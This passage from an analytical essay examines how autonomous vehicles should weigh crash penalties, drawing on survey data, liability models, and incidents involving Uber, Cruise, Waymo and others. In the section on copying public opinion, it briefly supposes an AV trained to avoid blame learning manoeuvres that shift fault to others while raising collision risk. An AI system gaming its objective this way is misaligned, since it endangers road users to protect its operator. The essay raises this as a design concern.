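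These answers concerned a technology that was still hypothetical for most participants. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of passengers who soon go from nervous to comfortable, and sometimes too trusting. Opinion also changed quickly without direct experience. In American Automobile Association polls cited in the Shariff and Rachlinski papers, the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78% to 63% within about a year, and was back up to 73% by April 2018. Answers from people who regularly ride in robotaxis would be a better basis for a payoff today than answers from 2018.

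### From ratings to a crash penalty

Michieli and Badia penalise an AV's crash 1.25 times as heavily as a human driver's if the cyclist was walking and 1.5 times as heavily if she was riding. The table compares these ratios with the experimental results.

| Measure | AV compared with human driver |
|---|---|
| Michieli and Badia's crash penalty | 1.25 and 1.5 |
| Judges' average share of fault | 1.21 |
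| Judges' average damages | 1.29 |
| Judges' median damages | 1 |
| Blame in Liu and Du's crash | 1.07 |
| Blame in Chu and colleagues' crash | 1.28 |
| Safety demanded for injuries | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| Safety demanded for deaths | 4.7 to 5.5 |

Several results are close to 1.25, but this is weaker support than it looks because the ratio of two ratings depends on where the scale starts. Chu and colleagues' scale ran from 1 to 10, so 6.73 against 5.24 gives 1.28. If the same ten choices had been labelled 0 to 9, the same opinions would have given averages of 5.73 and 4.24, and a ratio of 1.35. Ratings also have a maximum, so someone who gives a human driver 10 can't give a machine more.

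The effect size doesn't help either, because it measures the gap relative to how much participants disagree with one another. If everyone had given nearly the same answers, a gap of a tenth of a point could have produced a huge effect size.

The ratio of damages is easier to interpret because money has a true zero. But the damages cover only pain and suffering, because the parties in the scenario had already settled the medical bills and lost wages. If those had come to another $250,000 in both versions, the company's total cost would have been only 1.15 times as high with the self-driving taxi.

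However, a company pays only if the court finds it sufficiently at fault, and the pedestrian was 1.31 times as likely to recover something when the taxi was self-driving (67% against 51%). Multiplying this by 1.29 for the higher average award gives about 1.7. This figure is rough because the two experiments involved different injuries and the calculation ignores how the pedestrian's share of the fault reduces her award. Still, it suggests that a surcharge of 25% to 50% is plausible if the payoff represents what a company expects to pay in court.

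The best experiment for setting a surcharge would have people choose between road policies that lead to different numbers of deaths from AVs and from human drivers. Their choices would show how many deaths of one kind they treat as equal to one of the other. In *Death by automation*, Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2020) estimated such weights and found that people gave more weight to deaths caused by AVs. Their university, TU Delft, attributes part of the difference to a reference-level effect, in which the importance of one more death depends on how many there are already. If AVs cause few deaths now, each additional one stands out. That part of the surcharge should shrink as AVs become common and their share of road deaths grows.

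In the cyclist game itself, none of these ratios would change what the AV does, because stopping is its dominant action.

### Should designers copy the public?

Suppose people really do consider a machine's crash worse. It doesn't follow that an engineer should program an AV to treat it that way.

Rachlinski and Wistrich argue that equal injuries should count equally: "A serious injury is a serious injury, whatever its cause." In their view, a sensible transport system keeps the total cost of accidents as low as possible. They worry that extra liability would slow the adoption of vehicles that could eventually be much safer than human drivers.

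A planner who used the surcharge to decide when to allow AVs would run into this problem. At a ratio of 1.25, the planner would allow AVs only if they caused fewer than 80 crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have caused. At 4.7, the limit is 21, so the planner would turn down AVs that kill 22 people where human drivers would have killed 100. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that allowing AVs once they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

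The public's reaction can still do harm, whether or not it is reasonable. Shariff and colleagues expect that accidents during an early rollout could make people reluctant to ride in AVs, and that this reluctance could be hard to undo. People who refuse to ride in AVs get no benefit from the vehicles' safety. Shariff and colleagues also point to betrayal aversion, people's especially strong reaction when something meant to protect them causes harm. In one experiment they describe, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. An AV sold mainly on its safety could provoke the same reaction when it crashes.

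Chu and colleagues are less sure that the harsher judgement is a mistake. It could be sensible caution about an unfamiliar technology, or a fair demand that a machine should do better than a person. It could also put useful pressure on manufacturers. Another argument for it is that a fault in one AV may exist in every car that runs the same program, whereas one person's lapse is little evidence about other drivers. That is a good reason to investigate an AV's crash more thoroughly and to raise the estimated chance of another one, but not to count the first victim's injury as any worse.

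Anyone who sets payoffs to match public opinion also has to include the opinions that favour machines. Awad and colleagues' results would justify a smaller penalty for the machine's mistakes in cars with a human backup. The researchers fear that juries will blame manufacturers too little in such cases, as they did before the 1960s, when cars protected their occupants badly, and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary.

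In some versions of the judges' experiment, the human driver was named Brad or Bonnie. Judges assigned 39% of the fault to Brad and 47% to Bonnie, a ratio of 1.21, which is the same as the ratio between the self-driving taxi and human drivers overall. The gap in average fault between Brad and Bonnie could have been due to chance, but significantly more judges gave Bonnie at least half of the fault. Nobody would propose a higher crash penalty for women on this evidence, and harsher judgement of AVs can't, by itself, justify a surcharge for them either.

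It therefore seems best to give the same injury the same penalty whether a person or a machine is driving, and to enter lawsuits and lost customers as separate costs to the company. Readers can then see how much of a penalty represents harm to people and how much represents the reaction to it. Modellers can also update the second part when attitudes change, without revising the value of an injury.

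Keeping them separate also matters because an AV trained to avoid blame could learn to favour manoeuvres that leave someone else at fault, even if they make a collision more likely. Awad and colleagues describe a similar problem with human drivers, who learn not to correct a machine's mistaken override because doing so might make the crash their fault.

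## What crashes have cost driverless-car operators, and how the cars were retuned

Companies that operate driverless cars have paid compensation and fines, and lost permits, after crashes. If an AV's crash payoff represents its operator's loss, these losses are the most direct evidence of how large the payoff should be, more direct than opinion surveys, which show how people say they would judge a machine's crash.

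### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. It had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, so that false alarms would not make the car brake suddenly. Uber had accepted a higher risk of collision in return for a smoother ride, which is the kind of trade-off a payoff table makes explicit.

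The Board's main finding was that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management, Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) quotes an earlier letter in which a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The only person convicted was the safety driver, which fits Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more than the machine when both make mistakes.

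Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks for an undisclosed sum. Arizona's governor suspended the company's tests in the state, and Uber stopped testing everywhere for nine months. It sold its self-driving division in December 2020, but the division had been losing a lot of money regardless of the crash, so the sale can't be attributed entirely to it.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

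On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise kept operating for three more weeks. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then suspended its driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had played the full video.

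| Consequence for Cruise | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the woman, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | The crash |
| Recall of 950 cars to change the software | The crash |
| Three penalties totalling about $2.1 million | How Cruise reported the crash |
| Loss of its California driverless permits | Both |
| Chief executive's resignation and job cuts for about a quarter of staff | Both |
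| GM's decision to stop funding robotaxis in December 2024 | Both, along with costs and competition |

Cruise's penalties were $112,500 from California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal case over a false report. Together they were much less than the reported settlement. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties or the settlement did. We can't tell whether the state would still have suspended the permits if Cruise had described the dragging clearly on the first day.

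GM had spent over $10 billion on Cruise by the time it withdrew. Using that whole sum as the crash payoff would exaggerate the penalty, because part of the loss came from what managers told regulators after a crash. Yielding more often can reduce the chance of a crash, but it has no effect on how honestly the company reports one.

### Incidents and investigations in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has faced several investigations, but its losses have been far smaller than Cruise's. In January 2026, one of its cars struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo said that the child ran out from behind an SUV and that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child.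 It estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026). Such a recall is mainly a software change, so it costs much less than replacing parts in thousands of cars. In August, Waymo opened its service to the public in Dallas and Houston.

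Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled its whole fleet in July after one of its cars drove into a smoke-covered fire scene on 20 June (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). The car was empty and nobody was hurt. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *感知系统缺陷导致车辆冲进火场，亚马逊召回105辆Zoox无人出租车* (2026) that the recall covered 105 vehicles, and that Zoox had also recalled software several times in 2025 for problems such as crossing lanes and mispredicting the movements of cars and pedestrians.

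Tesla began its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat. Within days, NHTSA was asking about apparent traffic violations, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). On 3 September 2026, Tesla put the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service there. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones, and its file, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes.

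Tesla's most serious cases involve cars with a driver who is supposed to supervise. In June 2026, a Tesla using an automated driving feature crashed into a Texas house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, prompting a special federal investigation, according to Associated Press' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026). In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot and reaching for a dropped phone. The jury found the driver two-thirds at fault and Tesla one-third. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the other $200 million was punitive damages.

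### Would a human driver have paid as much?

Human drivers killed more than 6,000 pedestrians in the United States in 2018. Few of those deaths led to a national investigation or made news abroad, as Herzberg's did. A sober driver who stays at the scene often faces no serious criminal charge, and an insurer usually pays compensation up to the policy limit.

The reported Cruise settlement, $8 million to $12 million for a very serious injury, was at least 500 times the $15,000 of cover that drivers in California needed in 2023 for injuring one person. Much of the difference reflects Cruise's greater ability to pay. The settlement was not obviously too large for the harm done, since the US government values preventing one death at $14.2 million. People hit by poorly insured drivers may instead receive too little.

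The $200 million in punitive damages in the Miami case is easier to call a surcharge, because it came on top of compensation. But the jury was punishing Tesla's conduct, and a carmaker that knowingly sold faulty brakes could face punitive damages too. The award therefore doesn't establish that a crash costs more because a machine was driving.

AVs also attract attention when they are not at fault, or when nobody is hurt. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped within 13 feet of a two-year-old who had fallen in a San Francisco crosswalk. Waymo said the car would not have hit her. In July 2026, a woman in Los Angeles was in critical condition after a car hit her and then, by Waymo's account, swerved into one of its vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco ran the story as *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle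 in Southern California* (2026). In November, a fast-moving car in Phoenix hit a Waymo that had stopped at a junction. The Machine Record's database entry, *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, also leads with the robotaxis.

Bad publicity can lose an operator customers or political support, but the dollar value of that loss can't be estimated from headlines. The coverage does suggest that any penalty for publicity applies to crashes an AV is involved in but didn't cause, as well as to those it caused. To reduce that penalty, an AV must also avoid crashes that would result from other people's mistakes.

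The company bears most of these consequences. In cars with a human backup, that person bears some of them, as Vasquez and the driver in the Miami case did. One crash can also have consequences for every car that runs the company's software, whereas a reckless human driver can lose only their own licence.

Uber and Cruise are also a misleading sample, because people remember them for ending badly. By June 2026, Waymo had been in roughly 180 crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault, and was still expanding. Even so, rare shutdowns can make up most of the average cost of a crash. Suppose one injury crash in a thousand ends a business worth $10 billion. That adds $10 million to the expected cost of every injury crash, about as much as the Cruise settlement. At that rate, there would be an 84% chance of seeing no shutdown in 180 crashes, so Waymo's record is consistent with an added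 cost of that size.

### How a liability rule divides the loss

Courts and legislators affect these payoffs by deciding who pays for crashes. Di and colleagues model this as a game in which a lawmaker first sets the standards of care, a single manufacturer then decides how good its AVs' sensors will be, and human drivers finally decide how careful to be when they meet an AV. More care makes crashes rarer and milder but takes money or effort.

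Each side wants to minimise its own costs:

- Drivers pay for their own care and their share of any crash.
- The manufacturer pays for sensors, all losses when two AVs collide, and a share when an AV collides with a human driver.
- The lawmaker counts everyone's crash losses and everyone's spending on care.

When an AV and a human-driven car collide, the AV's share of the loss is

s_A = (σ_A / c_A) / (σ_A / c_A + σ_H / c_H),

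where c_A and c_H are the care that the AV and the human take, and σ_A and σ_H are the standards that the law sets for them. If their care and their standards are equal, they split the loss evenly. If the AV's standard is then doubled, its share rises to two-thirds. On a loss of $120,000, the manufacturer would pay $80,000 instead of $60,000, and the driver would pay $40,000.

This differs from Michieli and Badia's surcharge, which raises only the AV's penalty. Here, when the law makes the manufacturer pay more, the human driver pays less by the same amount. In Di and colleagues' simulations, a rule that is very strict on AVs makes the manufacturer more careful and human drivers less careful.

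A heavier penalty therefore changes the behaviour of the manufacturer that bears it. The manufacturer moves first and can adjust its care gradually, unlike the players in a mixed equilibrium of Chicken. These are two of the exceptions that Hirshleifer and Rasmusen identified.

When the law holds AVs and human drivers to equal standards, drivers take less care around AVs than around one another. As AVs spread to about 70% of traffic, the manufacturer makes them more careful and drivers relax further, yet the total crash rate still falls. The rule that minimizes the lawmaker's total cost is stricter on human drivers while AVs make up less than half of traffic, and stricter on AVs after that. In this model, a surcharge on AVs is therefore hard to justify early on, when the public is most nervous about them. The early rule allows slightly more crashes than equal standards would, because the lawmaker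 also counts the cost of sensors.

Di and colleagues then let the AVs' market share fall as their crash losses rise. AVs reach 36% of traffic when their standard is five times the human's, but only 28% when the human's is five times theirs. In the model, stricter liability helps the technology spread because there are fewer crashes to frighten people, whereas Rachlinski and Wistrich worry that extra liability will slow it down. The model can't really settle this disagreement, because its market share depends only on crash losses and it leaves out buyers who would refuse an AV because better sensors had made it too expensive.

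The exact thresholds deserve little weight, since most of the parameters are illustrative. In one attempt to match the model to real data, Di and colleagues divide 69 crashes by 8,295 incidents in human driving and get 0.08, but the answer is 0.008. They compare this with Waymo's rate of 0.0027, from 25 collisions per 9,359 disengagements (occasions when a person had to take over from the software). The human rate is therefore about three times Waymo's, rather than the thirty times their figure implies. Even the corrected comparison is shaky, because incidents and disengagements are different kinds of event.

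### Britain's careful and competent driver

The law can also set a minimum level of safety instead of a price per crash. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for AVs to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The company behind an authorised self-driving system is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the system is in control.

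The Act is not yet fully in force. The government plans to complete the system in the second half of 2027 and to open a permit scheme for trials of taxi-like services before then. Waymo has named London and Munich as its first two European cities.

A careful and competent driver is a harder benchmark than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, an AV that crashes 80% as often as the average would make the roads safer but fall short of the British standard. Like the risk caps in reinforcement learning, the standard limits how often crashes may happen without specifying how bad each one is.

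The Act makes it a separate crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if someone is killed or badly hurt as a result. This distinguishes the consequences of a misleading report from those of the crash itself, which was hard to do in Cruise's case.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" driving

For years, Waymo's cars in San Francisco were known for letting others go first. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes them waiting at stop signs when another driver arrived at the same time. During 2025, people noticed them changing lanes more abruptly, pulling away faster and leaving smaller gaps.

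Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. He also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't block traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross the line to get past.

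None of these reasons implies that Waymo now thinks a crash is less serious. The company could have produced the same change by penalizing waiting more heavily, or by predicting more accurately when going is safe. Ludwick didn't say which settings had changed. In Michieli and Badia's game, a 3-point difference in the payoffs for meeting a waiting cyclist determines whether the AV always stops, so small changes to everyday payoffs can make a car much more assertive.

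Passengers and pedestrians experienced the change differently. One regular customer had avoided taking Waymos downtown after being stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but now found them as agile as an Uber driver. A man using a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. The crash risk may have been low, but the car's behaviour was less pleasant and harder to predict for him.

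In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't issue a ticket because California law at the time required that it go to a driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. Before that, the company's payoff for such a manoeuvre included no direct fine.

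### Passing stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the children are clear. Creeping past is illegal even if done safely. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports of Waymos illegally passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded another six, as Claims Journal reports.

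Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. Waymo reported no collisions in the recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. But NHTSA found that most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). On 6 November 2026, the agency opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked.

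Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus tickets since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that violations have stopped, since not every violation leads to a ticket and schools close for the summer.

The published findings don't establish that the more assertive driving led cars to pass buses, though the timing is consistent with a link. A car could also pass a bus because it failed to recognise the stop arm or misjudged when it was allowed to leave.

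These cases are useful to a modeller because the regulator acted without a crash. A penalty for passing a bus lowers the payoff for going even when no crash occurs. Like the pedestrian's fine in the opening example, it can make stopping the dominant action, which a heavier crash penalty alone can't do in Chicken. Regulators may therefore influence yielding more by penalising the failure to yield than by increasing crash penalties.

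### Do people take advantage of cautious cars?

Some people do take advantage of driverless vehicles' caution. Pedestrians deliberately stepped in front of the automated minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala, and Bindley's account suggests that San Francisco drivers had learned that a Waymo would let them in. In July 2023, activists in the city began immobilizing driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. In 2024, two men there stood in front of a Waymo to harass the woman inside, and the car stayed stopped while they blocked it.

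Millard-Ball predicted only some of this behaviour. A driver who cuts in front of a Waymo saves a few seconds, as in the game of Chicken. Someone who immobilises a car with a cone has no journey to speed up, so they are playing a different game. More assertive driving may discourage drivers from cutting in, but it won't help with the cone or with a person who is determined to stand in the road. In those cases the car needs remote assistance or police help, since driving on would mean hitting someone.

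These are individual reports, so we can't tell from them how common exploitation is. Crash figures are much better, but they don't measure exploitation. Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and count crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 |
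| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with about 65. If many people are stepping out in front of its cars, the cars are nearly always stopping in time. The low figures are consistent with this, because someone who makes a car stop causes a delay rather than an injury. Counts of hard braking and blocked journeys would be a better test of whether people are doing it.

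Waymo produces these figures itself, but from crash reports it must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the list of reports so that others can check it. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes that comparison slightly less favorable to its cars. The human benchmark excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The results apply only to Waymo, not to Tesla or Zoox.

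Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo had 3, and the gap is far too large to be luck. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* reports an objection from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year. But the strength of the statistical evidence depends on the number of crashes expected, not the fraction of national mileage. The objection is stronger for deaths alone, because at the average US rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, we would expect only about three over this distance.

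Waymo's cars would also keep their safety advantage over human drivers if a planner gave their crashes extra weight, for most plausible weights. Their rate of injury crashes is about 18% of the human benchmark, and counting each crash 1.5 times, the higher of Michieli and Badia's two ratios, would raise that to only 27%. The Chinese and South Korean participants in Liu and colleagues' surveys wanted AVs to be 2.4 to 4 times safer for injuries, and Waymo's cars are 5.6 times safer by their unweighted injury-crash rate.

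Front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, show the smallest improvement of any type in the breakdown, with 88 compared with 169 expected. Unexpected braking by an AV could contribute to such crashes, so more caution towards the road ahead is not always safer overall. But the totals include crashes in which another driver ran into a stopped Waymo, and they don't show how often unexpected braking was the cause.

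There is no sign so far that more assertive driving has made Waymo's cars more dangerous to people outside them. An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists than the human benchmark. Over 271.3 million miles, the reductions are 93% and 86%. Almost four-fifths of those miles came after the earlier analysis, so a sharp deterioration would have made the reductions smaller. Waymo's expansion into new areas could still hide a smaller change, and separate figures for the months before and after the retuning would make a fairer test.
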